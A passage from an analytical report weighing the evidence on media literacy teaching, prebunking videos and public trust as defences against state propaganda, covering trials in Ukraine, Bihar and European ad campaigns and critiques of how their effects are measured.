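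The weaker result on sound news matters because calling the reporter biased was a good answer for the manipulative story and a bad one for the sound report. A person who had simply become more suspicious would have done better on the first and worse on the second. Murrock and colleagues accept that the training may have made people more sceptical of news in general, and note that it spent more time on manipulation than on recognising good reporting. Among people who followed the news, 55 percent of participants trusted at least one source, compared with 50 percent of the comparison group, so there is no sign that the course destroyed trust. Still, because the test used only one story of each kind, nobody can tell how much of the 13 percent was discernment.

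It's also uncertain how much of the difference the course caused. People who give up half a day to learn about propaganda probably already cared about the news. Matching them with others of the same age and education does not fix this, because two 40-year-old graduates from Kharkiv can follow the news very differently. The results would look the same if keen news followers would have scored 13 percent higher without the course. Random assignment solves this by putting about as many keen people in each group, including people who are keen in ways no researcher thought to measure. The study did not use it, and the journal version, *Winning The War On State-Sponsored Propaganda*, calls the design quasi-experimental.

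The survey introduced a second round of selection, because only 207 of the 982 former participants who agreed to fill it in did so. The callers also reached 172 people who did not recall taking part in any training and who may well have learned the least. IREX was evaluating its own programme and had no pre-course test scores for comparison.

People's reports of their own habits are even harder to interpret. In the follow-up, 82 percent of participants said they cross-checked the news, against 72 percent of the comparison group. Only 32 percent of participants thought they had done so before the training, but when IREX surveyed people at the start of the course, 60 percent said they did. Murrock and colleagues consider the lower figure more valid because people who have taken the course better understand what cross-checking involves. That may be right, but people who have just improved themselves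 also tend to remember a worse starting point.

IREX later took the material into schools. In a 2018 pilot in four Ukrainian cities, teachers built the lessons into existing subjects for 8th- and 9th-graders, which is closer to the Finnish approach than a half-day seminar is. IREX reported that these pupils were 18 percent better than others at identifying false stories. Like the 13 percent figure, though, this result does not separate discernment from general scepticism.

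### The Bihar classroom experiment

The trial by Amar and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They know of no earlier rigorous test of a sustained classroom course, apart from a Nigerian study whose methods they doubt. Working with an agency of the Bihar state government, they offered teenagers aged 13 to 18 a free certificate course without telling them the subject. About 13,500 signed up in 583 villages. After sign-up, the researchers randomly assigned each village to media literacy or conversational English. Pupils in the two groups were therefore equally willing to take a course, and they spent the same number of hours in the same kind of class.

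The course had four 90-minute sessions between November 2023 and March 2024, with homework in between. Pupils learned what misinformation is, how their own biases and those of the media work, how to check a source, and what to do when a relative spreads something false. In one exercise, a pupil played a child correcting a parent at a family dinner, which is uncomfortable to do in rural Bihar. The examples were about health, and the course avoided politics because the government was involved.

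In the weeks after the last session, interviewers asked about 12,000 of the pupils to rate four true and four false health claims, only two of which had come up in class. About four months after the course, they phoned a random subset of 2,059 pupils and one parent or guardian of each. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Soon after the course | Four months later |
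|---|---|---|
| Discernment, health claims | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Discernment, political claims | not asked | 0.31 |
| Discernment in what they would share | 0.21 | not asked |
| Judging which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Preferring scientific medicine | 0.21 | not asked |
| Action against misinformation | no clear effect | not asked |
| Awareness of misinformation and bias | no clear effect | not asked |
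| Parents' discernment, health claims | not asked | 0.27 |

Amar and colleagues estimate that the course moved the median pupil from the 50th to the 61st percentile of the untrained group. That is a moderate effect, but large for this field. An earlier set of written tips raised discernment by 0.11 standard deviations among Indians who were mostly urban and online, but the same researchers found no effect when people received tips face to face. The Bihar figures include pupils who skipped classes. Pupils attended three of the four sessions on average, and the effect was larger for those who came.

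The result on political claims is the most useful for psychological defence. India held a general election between the two surveys, and the pupils rated stories that had gone viral during the campaign. The course had not covered those stories or any other politics. Schools cannot know which rumours a hostile state will spread in five years, so media literacy is worth teaching for this purpose only if pupils can apply it to subjects they did not study.

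Parents improved almost as much as their children on health claims, although they had not attended the lessons. Amar and colleagues think the parents may have learned from the homework and printed summaries. The researchers could not reliably detect an effect on the parents' other answers.

Nearly all of the improvement came from disbelieving false claims. In the first survey, trained pupils were also slightly more doubtful about true ones. Four months later that extra doubt had shrunk to 0.06 standard deviations for health and 0.01 for politics, neither clearly different from zero. So pupils had mostly become better at telling true claims from false ones. However, the true health claims were an easy test because they included "smoking causes lung cancer", which nearly everyone already believed and would still believe with a little extra suspicion. A surprising but genuine announcement from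 an election authority would be easier to doubt. The true political stories are better evidence because they were new to the test and the training did not make pupils doubt them more.

Amar and colleagues also argue that slightly more doubt is an acceptable trade-off in India, where well-known channels passed off video game footage as real combat during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan. This argument is much less persuasive for Sweden or Finland, where the main broadcasters are usually right and a hostile state may want people to stop believing them. At the second survey, trained pupils trusted reliable sources slightly less than untrained pupils did, by 0.07 standard deviations. The difference could be due to chance, but anyone repeating the trial in northern Europe should watch it closely.

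The course had less effect on what pupils were willing to do. Interviewers offered them a lottery for a subscription to either a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and asked whether they would volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to dispel rumours in a crisis. Overall, training made no clear difference to these choices, although boys became more willing to act. Trained pupils said they were less likely to pass on a friend's false story, but no more likely to correct the friend. They were also no better than untrained pupils at defining the biases they had studied, which suggests that a written exam on the concepts would be a poor way to judge such a course.

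The two groups had different teachers, recruited separately, so part of the effect may come from better teaching. The course was also an unusual event in places where good lessons are rare, and only 19 percent of the pupils used the internet. Pupils also had a lot of room to improve, as 55 percent of the untrained group believed that exorcism can cure a snake bite. Amar and colleagues see no reason why such a course would fail in richer countries with engaging schools. That seems a sensible guess, but pupils who start with fewer false beliefs have less to gain.

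The cost was about $4.84 per pupil, and the researchers calculate that it would fall below $1 if ordinary schoolteachers gave the lessons and nobody had to write the curriculum again. But they had hired outside teachers because of overwork and absenteeism in Bihar's public schools, and the trial did not test whether the lessons would work when taught by ordinary schoolteachers.

### Why an hour of training failed in the same state

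An earlier study by one of the same researchers, *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021), tested an hour of training for adults in Bihar during the 2019 general election and found no significant improvement on average among 1,224 people. Supporters of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) became less able to recognise false stories that favoured their own side.

Badrinathan's working paper describes training that took place in people's homes. A visitor showed them how to run a reverse image search and use a fact-checking website, then explained why each of four political stories was false. Some people saw corrections of pro-BJP stories and others of anti-BJP ones. The control group heard about plastic pollution. Two weeks later everyone judged fourteen stories, twelve of them false. Because most of the stories were false, simply becoming more sceptical of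 everything would have improved people's scores, yet there was still no average gain.

The obvious difference between the two trials is the amount of teaching, which was one hour in the earlier trial and six hours over 14 weeks in the later one. In *Media Literacy Interventions*, Jeong, Cho and Hwang (2012) combined results from 51 earlier interventions on many kinds of media effect and found that those with more sessions worked better. Pupils in Bihar needed at least two sessions to show any effect and three for most outcomes. Amar and colleagues warn against relying on that pattern, because pupils who kept attending probably differed from those who stopped.

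The topic differed as well. In 2019 the visitor arrived in the middle of a campaign and told people that particular stories about their party or its opponents were false. A BJP supporter could easily take that as an attack and defend the story. The teenagers practised on cow urine and papaya leaves. Some Indian politicians do promote such remedies, but the lessons did not ask anyone to side against a party. In the first survey, which covered health but not politics, Amar and colleagues found that the course worked about equally well for pupils whose households favoured different parties. (Their measure was crude. They could not ask about party preference directly, so they inferred it from what local leaders said about how each sub-caste voted.)

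The adults also had less to learn. Even without the training, they recognised almost 10 of the 12 false stories on average, and fewer than one in ten people believed half of them. Their age may matter too, since a teenager in a class of friends is better placed to change habits than an adult answering questions at home.

No experiment has varied these things one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. I wouldn't explain the results of the two trials by dose alone, because six hours of correcting party rumours might have annoyed the BJP's supporters even more. A school system could test this cheaply by giving the same course with examples of miracle cures in some classes and current political rumours in others. If the miracle-cure examples work better even for judging political claims, an agency that wants pupils to resist rumours about NATO should probably teach with examples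 that aren't about NATO.

### Short messages against Russian propaganda

Governments and platforms like short messages because they can reach millions of people at little cost. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested some that IREX had developed. *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* (2020) reports one of the first randomised trials to use real Russian propaganda, political memes aimed at Americans on the left and the right. Some participants watched a short media literacy video, and others saw a label revealing the memes' source. Both measures made certain groups of participants, sorted by their news habits, less willing to "like" the memes.

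According to IREX, less than two minutes of exposure made strongly partisan users 8 to 17 percent less likely to "like" a Russian meme. This is encouraging because courses usually struggle to reach partisans. But the effects appeared only in some groups and for some kinds of meme, and when researchers examine many combinations, a few will show an effect by chance. People were also reporting which memes they would "like", which is easier than changing what they do on their own feeds. Fewer likes show better judgement only if the same people remain as willing to "like" accurate political posts.

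Analysing propaganda can improve people's media literacy without turning them away from it. *Puncturing the Propaganda Bubble* reports a six-week panel experiment in which 1,176 Russian adults analysed state television's reporting, with some also analysing more balanced channels. Two weeks after the last exercise, their media literacy and knowledge of the news had improved, but their view of state media and how much of it they consumed had not changed.

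### What the reviews find about durability and behaviour

Reviews of the field are favourable overall. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and found a generally positive effect. *The Potential for Media Literacy to Combat Misinformation* (Anstead, Edwards and colleagues) looked at research from 2011 to 2021 and concluded that the more effective approaches get people to think consciously about what they are reading, but that effects vary over time.

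Droog and colleagues give more detail on what improves. They counted the results for each outcome in studies published up to the end of 2022:

| Outcome | Better | Worse | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging false items | 40 | 0 | 11 |
| Judging true items | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Discernment | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Beliefs about the topic | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Attitudes to the topic | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Intentions to act | 4 | 0 | 6 |
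| Behaviour | 0 | 0 | 1 |

More than half of the experiments tested some form of inoculation, but those that tested ordinary media literacy lessons had much the same results. The lessons improved people's judgement of false items in 15 of 18 cases, worsened their judgement of true ones in 4 of 8, and did not change beliefs about the topic in any of 3. These counts weight tiny and large effects equally, so they don't measure how much people improved. They do show that the extra doubt about true claims in the first Bihar survey is a common side effect of training.

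The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is a bigger problem for psychological defence. People can learn that a claim is false and still be influenced by it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A parent in Malmö might accept that social workers do not kidnap Muslim children and still feel more uneasy about social services than before hearing the rumour. If the operation's aim was to weaken trust, it could succeed even among people who score perfectly on a test of true and false headlines. Droog and colleagues found one usable result on behaviour in the whole literature. It concerned which video people chose to watch next, and the intervention made no difference to that choice.

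How long the effects last is also uncertain, mainly because few researchers have checked. In 65 of the 80 experiments, they measured the outcome only straight after the lesson. When they waited, some effects lasted five weeks or three months, while others disappeared within one or two weeks. One media literacy lesson still had an effect after two weeks, but less than half the original one. By comparison, the fall from 0.32 to 0.26 in Bihar over about four months is small. Droog and colleagues suggest repeating the lessons, which schools can do easily. Adults are harder to bring back, and without repetition they may forget their training, as some Learn to Discern participants did.

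### What is known about Finnish schools

Finland teaches media literacy over a long period and through trusted teachers, an approach the Bihar results support. How much its pupils gain from it is unknown. Amar and colleagues could find no rigorous trial of this kind of schooling anywhere before their own, although governments had been adopting it for years. The Media Literacy Index does not measure what pupils gain, because it does not test anyone.

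Finnish law and policy have long supported media education, and schools have used the multiliteracy curriculum since 2016. In an international test of computer and information literacy, which includes judging online sources, Finnish eighth-graders scored above the average in both 2018 and 2023, but lower the second time. We can't tell from these scores how the students would have done without the lessons. The fall doesn't show that the lessons failed, because scores dropped in several other countries too.

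It is also risky to treat the Bihar course and the Finnish curriculum as evidence for each other, because the Bihar teaching was much more uniform. Every pupil there got the same four lessons from someone trained to give them. In Finland, a mathematics teacher might spend a double lesson on misleading graphs or mention them in passing, and you can't tell which from the national curriculum. A country that wants to copy either approach would be safer starting with a defined course, whose effect it can measure, and spreading the material across subjects later.

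The present curriculum cannot explain much about how Finnish voters have behaved so far, because hardly anyone old enough to vote has been through it from the beginning. A child who started school at seven in 2016 is now seventeen. Older Finns had earlier kinds of media education.

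## Does prebunking work outside the laboratory?

Prebunking works outside the laboratory in a narrow sense. After watching a short video about a manipulation tactic, people are slightly better at naming that tactic in a headline a day or two later. In the largest campaign so far, around the 2024 European elections, the gain was about 1.5 percentage points. No trial on a real platform has shown that viewers then believe or share fewer false stories, and much of the gain in naming tactics may disappear within weeks.

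Governments and platforms still have good reason to be interested in prebunking, because a video advert takes a minute or two to watch and can run just before an election.

### From McGuire's essays to short videos

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961, in experiments on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He suspected that these "cultural truisms" would be easy to shake, because people had never had to defend them. Before students read an attack on a truism, McGuire gave some of them extra arguments in its favour. Students who instead read a few arguments against it, each with a refutation, held on to the belief better. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes two mechanisms behind this effect. People notice that their belief is vulnerable, which McGuire called threat, and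 they work out counterarguments before they need them.

Prebunking still follows the same steps. Suppose an election authority expects a rumour that officials are throwing away postal votes:

1. The authority warns voters that someone may try to make them distrust the count.
2. It shows them a weak version of the rumour, such as a photo of ballot papers in a bin.
3. It explains the trick. The papers in the photo are spares that nobody filled in, and officials destroy spares after every election.
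4. When the real rumour arrives, voters recognise it and already have an answer.

### Warning about a claim or about a technique

The prebunking in the ballot example targets a specific claim. Much of the early evidence for this approach concerns climate change. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes an experiment in which researchers warned people that some political actors try to mislead the public about the climate, and gave them facts to refute the misinformation before they saw it. This partially protected them. A review, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, reports another experiment in which people were fully protected even when the misinformation came a week after the warning.

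Results were less encouraging in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024), which tested warnings about dubious experts. The warnings put people off unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation itself.

To prebunk a claim, the defender also has to anticipate it. The United States and Britain had intelligence about Russia's plans in early 2022, but a municipality facing a rumour about its social workers usually has none. Someone must write a new message for each claim, though AI could speed this up, and the message may spread the rumour to people who would never have heard it. The defender also has to state what is true, which is awkward for a government during an election campaign.

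Prebunking a technique avoids these problems. It relies on an old finding that refuting one set of arguments also protects people against different ones. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites an earlier meta-analysis that found the protection to be about equally strong in both cases. Researchers therefore began to teach the methods that many false stories share. In the browser game Bad News, players act as someone who spreads fake news and learn the tricks by using them. Videos are quicker, and their examples are deliberately unpolitical. Some of the researchers wrote on the news site Context that one video explains a false dichotomy with a Star Wars scene in which Anakin Skywalker says that anyone who isn't with him is his enemy.

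The drawback is that a claim can use a manipulative technique and still be true. One test headline in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sick senior" who got "TERRIBLE medical care only after ENORMOUS wait". The headline is emotional, but it might be true. The researchers accept that content can be emotionally charged without being fallacious, but argue that people should recognise the emotional pressure in either case.

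### What the laboratory experiments found

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five 90-second videos, each with about 1,080 Americans. In each test, half of the participants watched the video and the rest watched one about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the tactic covered in the video while others covered a similar topic neutrally. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better the first group was than the second at telling the two kinds of post apart.

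| Tactic in the video | Recognising the tactic | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | no clear effect |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The effects on recognition are large for such a short lesson, but they are also the least surprising, because people were asked about a tactic just after watching a video that explained it. The effects on trust and sharing, which matter more, are at most about half as large.

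Most studies in the field have this bias towards immediate tests. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants, and 35 of those studies measured the outcome immediately.

Participants in these experiments also have little to distract them. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports five studies that used a simulated feed. Inoculation reduced engagement with emotional posts only when every post in the feed was invented and relevant to the task. The effect seemed to disappear when the researchers added real tweets or invented tweets that used other tactics.

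### Do people become more discerning or just more suspicious?

In 2023, critics argued that inoculation does not improve people's judgement. They reanalysed experiments on Bad News and a similar game and found that players had become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. According to *Helping people spot misinformation*, by the psychologist Stafford, another group collected its own data the following year and reached the same conclusion.

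Both sides use signal detection theory, which separates ability from suspicion. The theory assumes that every post gives a reader some feeling that it is manipulative. Ability is how much stronger that feeling is, on average, for manipulative posts than for credible ones. Suspicion depends on the reader's threshold, which is how strong the feeling must be before the reader calls a post manipulative. Researchers calculate both from the share of manipulative posts that the reader flags (H) and the share of credible posts that the reader flags by mistake (F).

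- Ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A lower c means a more suspicious reader.

Subtracting the share of credible posts flagged from the share of manipulative posts flagged can make greater suspicion look like better discernment. A reader might flag 50 percent of manipulative posts and 5 percent of credible ones before training, a gap of 45 points, then 69 percent and 13 percent afterwards, a gap of 56 points. But d′, which measures discernment, is about 1.6 both times, while c, which measures reluctance to flag posts, has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3. The reader has become more suspicious but no better at telling manipulative posts from credible ones.

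The proponents replied with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which applied the method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Its statistical model pooled the experiments while allowing their effects to differ. Both games and videos consistently made people better at telling misinformation from credible content, without making them distrust credible content in general.

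That is strong evidence against the claim that inoculation only makes people suspicious. However, as Stafford points out, the 33 experiments were run by inoculation's proponents. A larger sample cannot correct for the choice of test items. If the manipulative posts in an experiment are sensational and the credible ones aren't, a person can score well just by noticing the difference in tone.

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, removed that shortcut. In five studies with 7,286 participants, they based their headlines on real true and false news and varied whether each one was emotionally manipulative. The video helped people spot the manipulation but not tell true headlines from false ones. They got better at that only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy, mainly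 because they believed more of the true headlines. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers' explanation is that people tend to overlook accuracy when they use social media. The team included Stephan Lewandowsky and Beth Goldberg, who had helped to develop the videos, so it was unlikely to be biased against them.

These findings are compatible. The videos probably teach people to recognise a tactic, but this helps them judge truth only to the extent that false stories use the tactic more than true ones do. That is a serious limit for a psychological defence agency, because warnings from real authorities are often frightening and a competent propagandist can write calmly.

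The most detailed recent test, *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to both sides. It tested videos on scapegoating, missing context and personal discrediting with 19,735 participants aged 45 and over. Viewers of the 50-second versions became slightly better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. They did not rate neutral posts as more manipulative than the comparison group did, which suggests that the videos did not make them generally distrustful.

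But viewers were also more likely to mistake neutral posts for manipulative ones, choosing a tactic from a list instead of "none of the above". The paper's measure of "technique discernment" hides this problem. It subtracts the share of neutral posts that people labelled correctly from the share of manipulative posts that they labelled correctly, so the score rises when people mislabel more neutral posts. When the separate effects are converted into percentages, viewers of the longer scapegoating video recognised the tactic in roughly 14 more of every 100 manipulative posts and wrongly saw a tactic in roughly 8 more of every 100 neutral ones, a net gain of about 6 points.

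### The national and platform campaigns

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online harms, has run most of the large campaigns, usually with the non-profit Moonshot. Goldberg, Jigsaw's head of research, told TIME before the 2024 European elections that prebunking "works like a vaccine". The table compares these campaigns with academic trials on Instagram and X. The trial results need more explanation. Gains are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

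| Campaign or trial | Reach | Outcome | Gain | Delay before measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, YouTube (published 2022) | 5.4 million saw the advert, 967,000 watched at least 30 seconds | Naming the tactic in a headline | About 5 | Median of 18 hours |
| Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, 2022 | A quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks in two weeks | Recognising false claims or tactics | 8 percent | Survey after the first two weeks |
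| Germany, 2023 | About 50 million, together with a campaign in Indonesia | Naming the tactic | 5.4 | Not reported by Moonshot |
| Five EU countries, 2024 | Over 120 million | Naming the tactic | 1.5 | Up to 48 hours |
| Ukraine, 2024 | Roughly 5.7 million, implied by Moonshot's estimate | Naming the tactic | 8.7 | Not reported by Moonshot |
| United Kingdom, Instagram, 2025 | 376,000, of whom 45,000 watched at least half | Choosing between two tactics | 21, and 22 at follow-up | 1 to 10 days, then five months |
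| X, 2021 and 2022 | About 7.5 percent of 968,000 targeted accounts | Posting and sharing | No meaningful change | Hours to days |

An American experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues set the pattern for later ones. They ran a prebunking advert before YouTube videos and asked a random 30 percent of its viewers one question within a day. They compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the advert. Viewers did better overall, but the gain fell just short of the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them. The gain also varied between headlines, and viewers did no better than other users on one about an airline's heartwarming gesture. Every headline in the test used a manipulation tactic, so the experiment couldn't show whether viewers had also started seeing tactics in ordinary news that used none.

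In Central Europe, Jigsaw had a more specific aim, which Friends of Europe's *Disinformation as a weapon of war* describes as warning millions of people about manipulation of their attitudes to Ukrainian refugees. Google's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* reports the campaign's reach and says that viewers became better at recognising the tactics. The 8 percent figure comes from Cybersecurity Help's *Google's prebunking study shows a rise in users capable of spotting disinformation*, which describes the outcome as identifying false claims. In Germany a year later, the videos did not mention the war, energy or Covid-19, to avoid deepening divisions. This kept Google out of politics but left viewers to apply the lesson to Russian propaganda themselves.

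The 2024 European campaign had the best survey, with 304,565 people in four countries. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* reports no effect for one of the three videos in Germany and two of them in Poland. Its headline figure, that at least 1.5 million viewers improved, comes from multiplying the gain for each video by the number of people it reached. Reach was counted separately for each video, so someone who saw all three may be counted three times. Moonshot also found in a later laboratory study that the videos on discrediting and scapegoating did much less for people with little education. The discrediting video improved discernment by 2.8 percent among the better educated and 0.15 percent among the others. If this pattern holds for the campaign, the adverts mostly help people who were probably easier to protect already.

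Moonshot also says the videos activated "an instinct to pause" before sharing misleading material. The paper by Biddlestone and colleagues on the same laboratory study does not support this. Viewers became more willing to share neutral posts, but their willingness to share manipulative ones mostly did not fall. Viewers of the longer video about scapegoating were slightly more willing to share posts that used scapegoating.

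Ukraine's campaign is the closest to a national psychological defence programme, because the state's Center for Countering Disinformation took part, along with fact-checkers and the public broadcaster. Alliance4Europe cites it as an example of what a state centre can do with partners. The campaign's videos used local influencers, humour and family conversations in the kitchen. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* estimates that 495,000 people improved. The video on astroturfing (faking grassroots support) had the largest gain, at 17.8 percent.

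Moonshot suggests that this video did so well because it gave people a label for something common in the Russian invasion. This also shows a weakness of the test, since people may have already understood fake grassroots support but been unable to pick "astroturfing" from a list because they didn't know the word. The campaign may have done more than teach vocabulary, but we can't tell from the surveys.

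### Why the Instagram gain lasted and the X trials found nothing

The 2025 Instagram trial produced by far the largest gain, and the gain had not shrunk after five months. van der Linden and colleagues showed young British adults a 19-second advert about emotional manipulation, with an invented headline linking yoga to cancer. Later they asked the viewers and a comparison group whether another headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. About 60 percent of the viewers who answered were right, compared with 38 percent of the comparison group. Five months later, the figures were 66 and 44 percent.

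Self-selection complicates the result. Only people who had watched at least half of the advert, 12 percent of those it reached, could get the question, and fewer than 1 percent of these viewers replied. The comparison group consisted of users born in April, July or October, whether or not they would have watched half of such a video. People who choose to watch an advert about manipulation may well have been better at spotting it beforehand. The researchers acknowledge this and note that Instagram does not allow true random assignment.

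The lack of decay, which the paper presents as encouraging, makes me more suspicious of the result. The effect of a lesson usually fades, but a pre-existing difference between the people being compared would still be there after five months. Even if the advert caused the whole gain, it helped about 9,700 of the 376,000 people it reached, or 2.6 percent, which is close to the European result.

The Instagram trial also counted clicks on a link to learn more about prebunking. These clicks were rare but about three times as frequent among people who had watched the advert, a difference that the same self-selection could explain. Only the trials on X measured what people posted and shared. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. They found no meaningful change in the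 anger and fear in users' posts or in how often users linked to unreliable news sites. In the pilot, about 0.47 percent of posts with links led to unreliable sites in both groups.

This is weak evidence that the video failed, because X showed it to so few of the people in the study. If everyone who saw it had then posted 10 percent fewer unreliable links, the average for the whole treated group would have fallen only from 0.470 to about 0.467 percent. The researchers also showed that such data are easy to misread, because they could find significant effects in opposite directions depending on whether they compared a few hours or several days around the adverts.

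Recognising manipulative tactics does not necessarily change how people behave. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which briefing people about such tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed a chatbot's slanted advice.

### How many people are still better prepared a month later?

Campaign reports usually multiply reach by effect and stop there, which gives the number of people who improved at the time of the survey. A government that wants lasting resilience also needs to know how quickly the effect fades. The following calculation is illustrative:

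people still better prepared = reach × effect × 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time since the survey and h is the half-life, the time in which half of the effect disappears. If an advert reaches 100 million people and has an effect of 1.5 percentage points, close to the European figures, 1.5 million people are better prepared at the time of the survey. With a half-life of two weeks, that number halves twice in 28 days, to 375,000, or about one in 270 of those who saw the advert.

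| Assumed half-life | Still better prepared after 28 days |
|---|---|
| No decay | 1,500,000 |
| 28 days | 750,000 |
| 14 days | 375,000 |
| 7 days | 94,000 |
| 2 days | About 90 |

These half-lives are assumptions, but neither extreme is absurd. The Instagram result, taken at face value, implies no decay, while Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect of their emotional manipulation video decayed within 48 hours. Campaigns have put most of their effort into reach, which they could double with twice the money. The half-life matters far more than reach, but no large campaign has measured it with a properly randomised comparison group.

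Roozenbeek and colleagues paid five cents for each 30-second view on YouTube, so 100 million views would cost $5 million. By the calculation above, if the effect halves every two weeks, that is about $13 for each person who can still name the tactic a month later.

Reminders may make the protection from prebunking last longer. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments with 11,759 people, in which protection faded fairly quickly unless the researchers refreshed participants' memory. An agency could therefore repeat a short video every few weeks, although people may start to skip it.

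It could also time the adverts better. An effect that lasts a week is useful before an election if the adverts run in the final week, when fact-checkers have little time to respond to a new rumour. Such a short effect would do little against a story like the one about Swedish social services, which circulated for more than a year.

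## Does public trust protect a society, and can a state build it?

Media literacy lessons teach people to check surprising claims against a reliable source, which works only if a reliable source exists and people trust it. In countries where more people trust the news media, fewer people say they come across made-up stories, but nobody has shown that trust is the reason. Experiments show that an institution can raise confidence in itself by being open about how it works, at least among survey respondents. Larger measures, such as public broadcasting, have a sensible rationale but have not been tested in a comparable way.

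### How trust is supposed to help

Suppose a rumour spreads in Gothenburg that officials threw away postal votes. The election authority denies it, a reporter from the public broadcaster goes to the count and finds nothing wrong, and a woman who worked at the polling station tells her neighbours the same. Anyone who trusts one of these sources can dismiss the rumour without investigating it. People who trust none of them have to investigate it themselves or turn to a source they like better, which may be the one that spread the rumour.

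The value of a denial depends on what people think the authority would have said if the rumour were true. Suppose a voter thinks a rumour is 50 percent likely to be true and expects the authority to deny any false rumour. If she thinks it would also deny a true one 20 percent of the time, its denial should lower her estimate to about 17 percent. If she thinks it would deny a true one 90 percent of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

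So a correction works best when it comes from an institution that people have seen admit its mistakes. If an authority denies everything, people learn almost nothing from its denial about the postal votes, even if it is right. But people who think an authority never lies will drop every rumour it denies, including the true ones.

### What comparisons between countries show

In *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) compared 18 Western democracies on seven conditions. They expected a country to be more resilient if people trusted the news, public broadcasters were strong and large audiences shared the same news sources. They expected it to be less resilient if society was polarised, populist rhetoric was common, many people used social media for news, or the advertising market was big enough to make false stories profitable.

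They reason that people who distrust established media turn to alternative outlets, where disinformation is more common. A strong public broadcaster should help by teaching people more about public affairs, which makes them harder to mislead. It may also push commercial rivals to compete on quality.

Canada and most of Northern and Western Europe were the most resilient to disinformation. This group included the United Kingdom, although Humprecht and colleagues also call disinformation a major problem in the Brexit campaign. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a polarised group. The United States was in a group of its own, with a huge advertising market, weak public media and a fragmented audience.

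To test whether the seven conditions matter, the study used a survey in which people reported whether they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. Together, the conditions explained 83 percent of the differences between countries. Media trust was one of three that clearly mattered, along with social media use and market size.

The answers record only what people think they saw. As Humprecht and colleagues acknowledge, people who believe a false story will not report it as false. The opposite error is just as likely, because people who distrust the news will call more of it made up. Since the figures for trust and exposure came from the same survey, a country full of suspicious people would score low on trust and high on exposure even if it had no more disinformation than its neighbours.

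When Humprecht and colleagues replaced the survey answers with experts' ratings, media trust no longer predicted the outcome. The experts rated disinformation spread by a country's own government and parties, so their ratings are not a good measure of foreign operations either. The seven conditions now explained 40 percent of the differences between countries. With only 18 countries, seven sets of random numbers would explain about 41 percent on average, so the conditions did no better than chance unless the 40 percent figure already corrects for this.

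*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* repeated the analysis for 20 European countries, adding Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia and leaving out North America. Countries with more media trust still reported less exposure, but this link was not statistically significant once the model included the other conditions.

| Analysis | Countries | Measure of disinformation | Did media trust predict it? |
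|---|---|---|---|
| Humprecht and colleagues | 18 | People's own reports | Yes |
| The same, with another measure | 18 | Experts' ratings of domestic disinformation | No |
| *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies*, original model | 20 | People's own reports | Not clearly |
| The same, adding political control of the media | 20 | People's own reports | Yes, depending on that control |

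All of this evidence is correlational, and none of the measures shows whether people believed a hostile story or changed their behaviour because of it. Causation could also run the other way, since disinformation may lower trust. Something else, such as honest government, could also affect both.

### Trust in captured media

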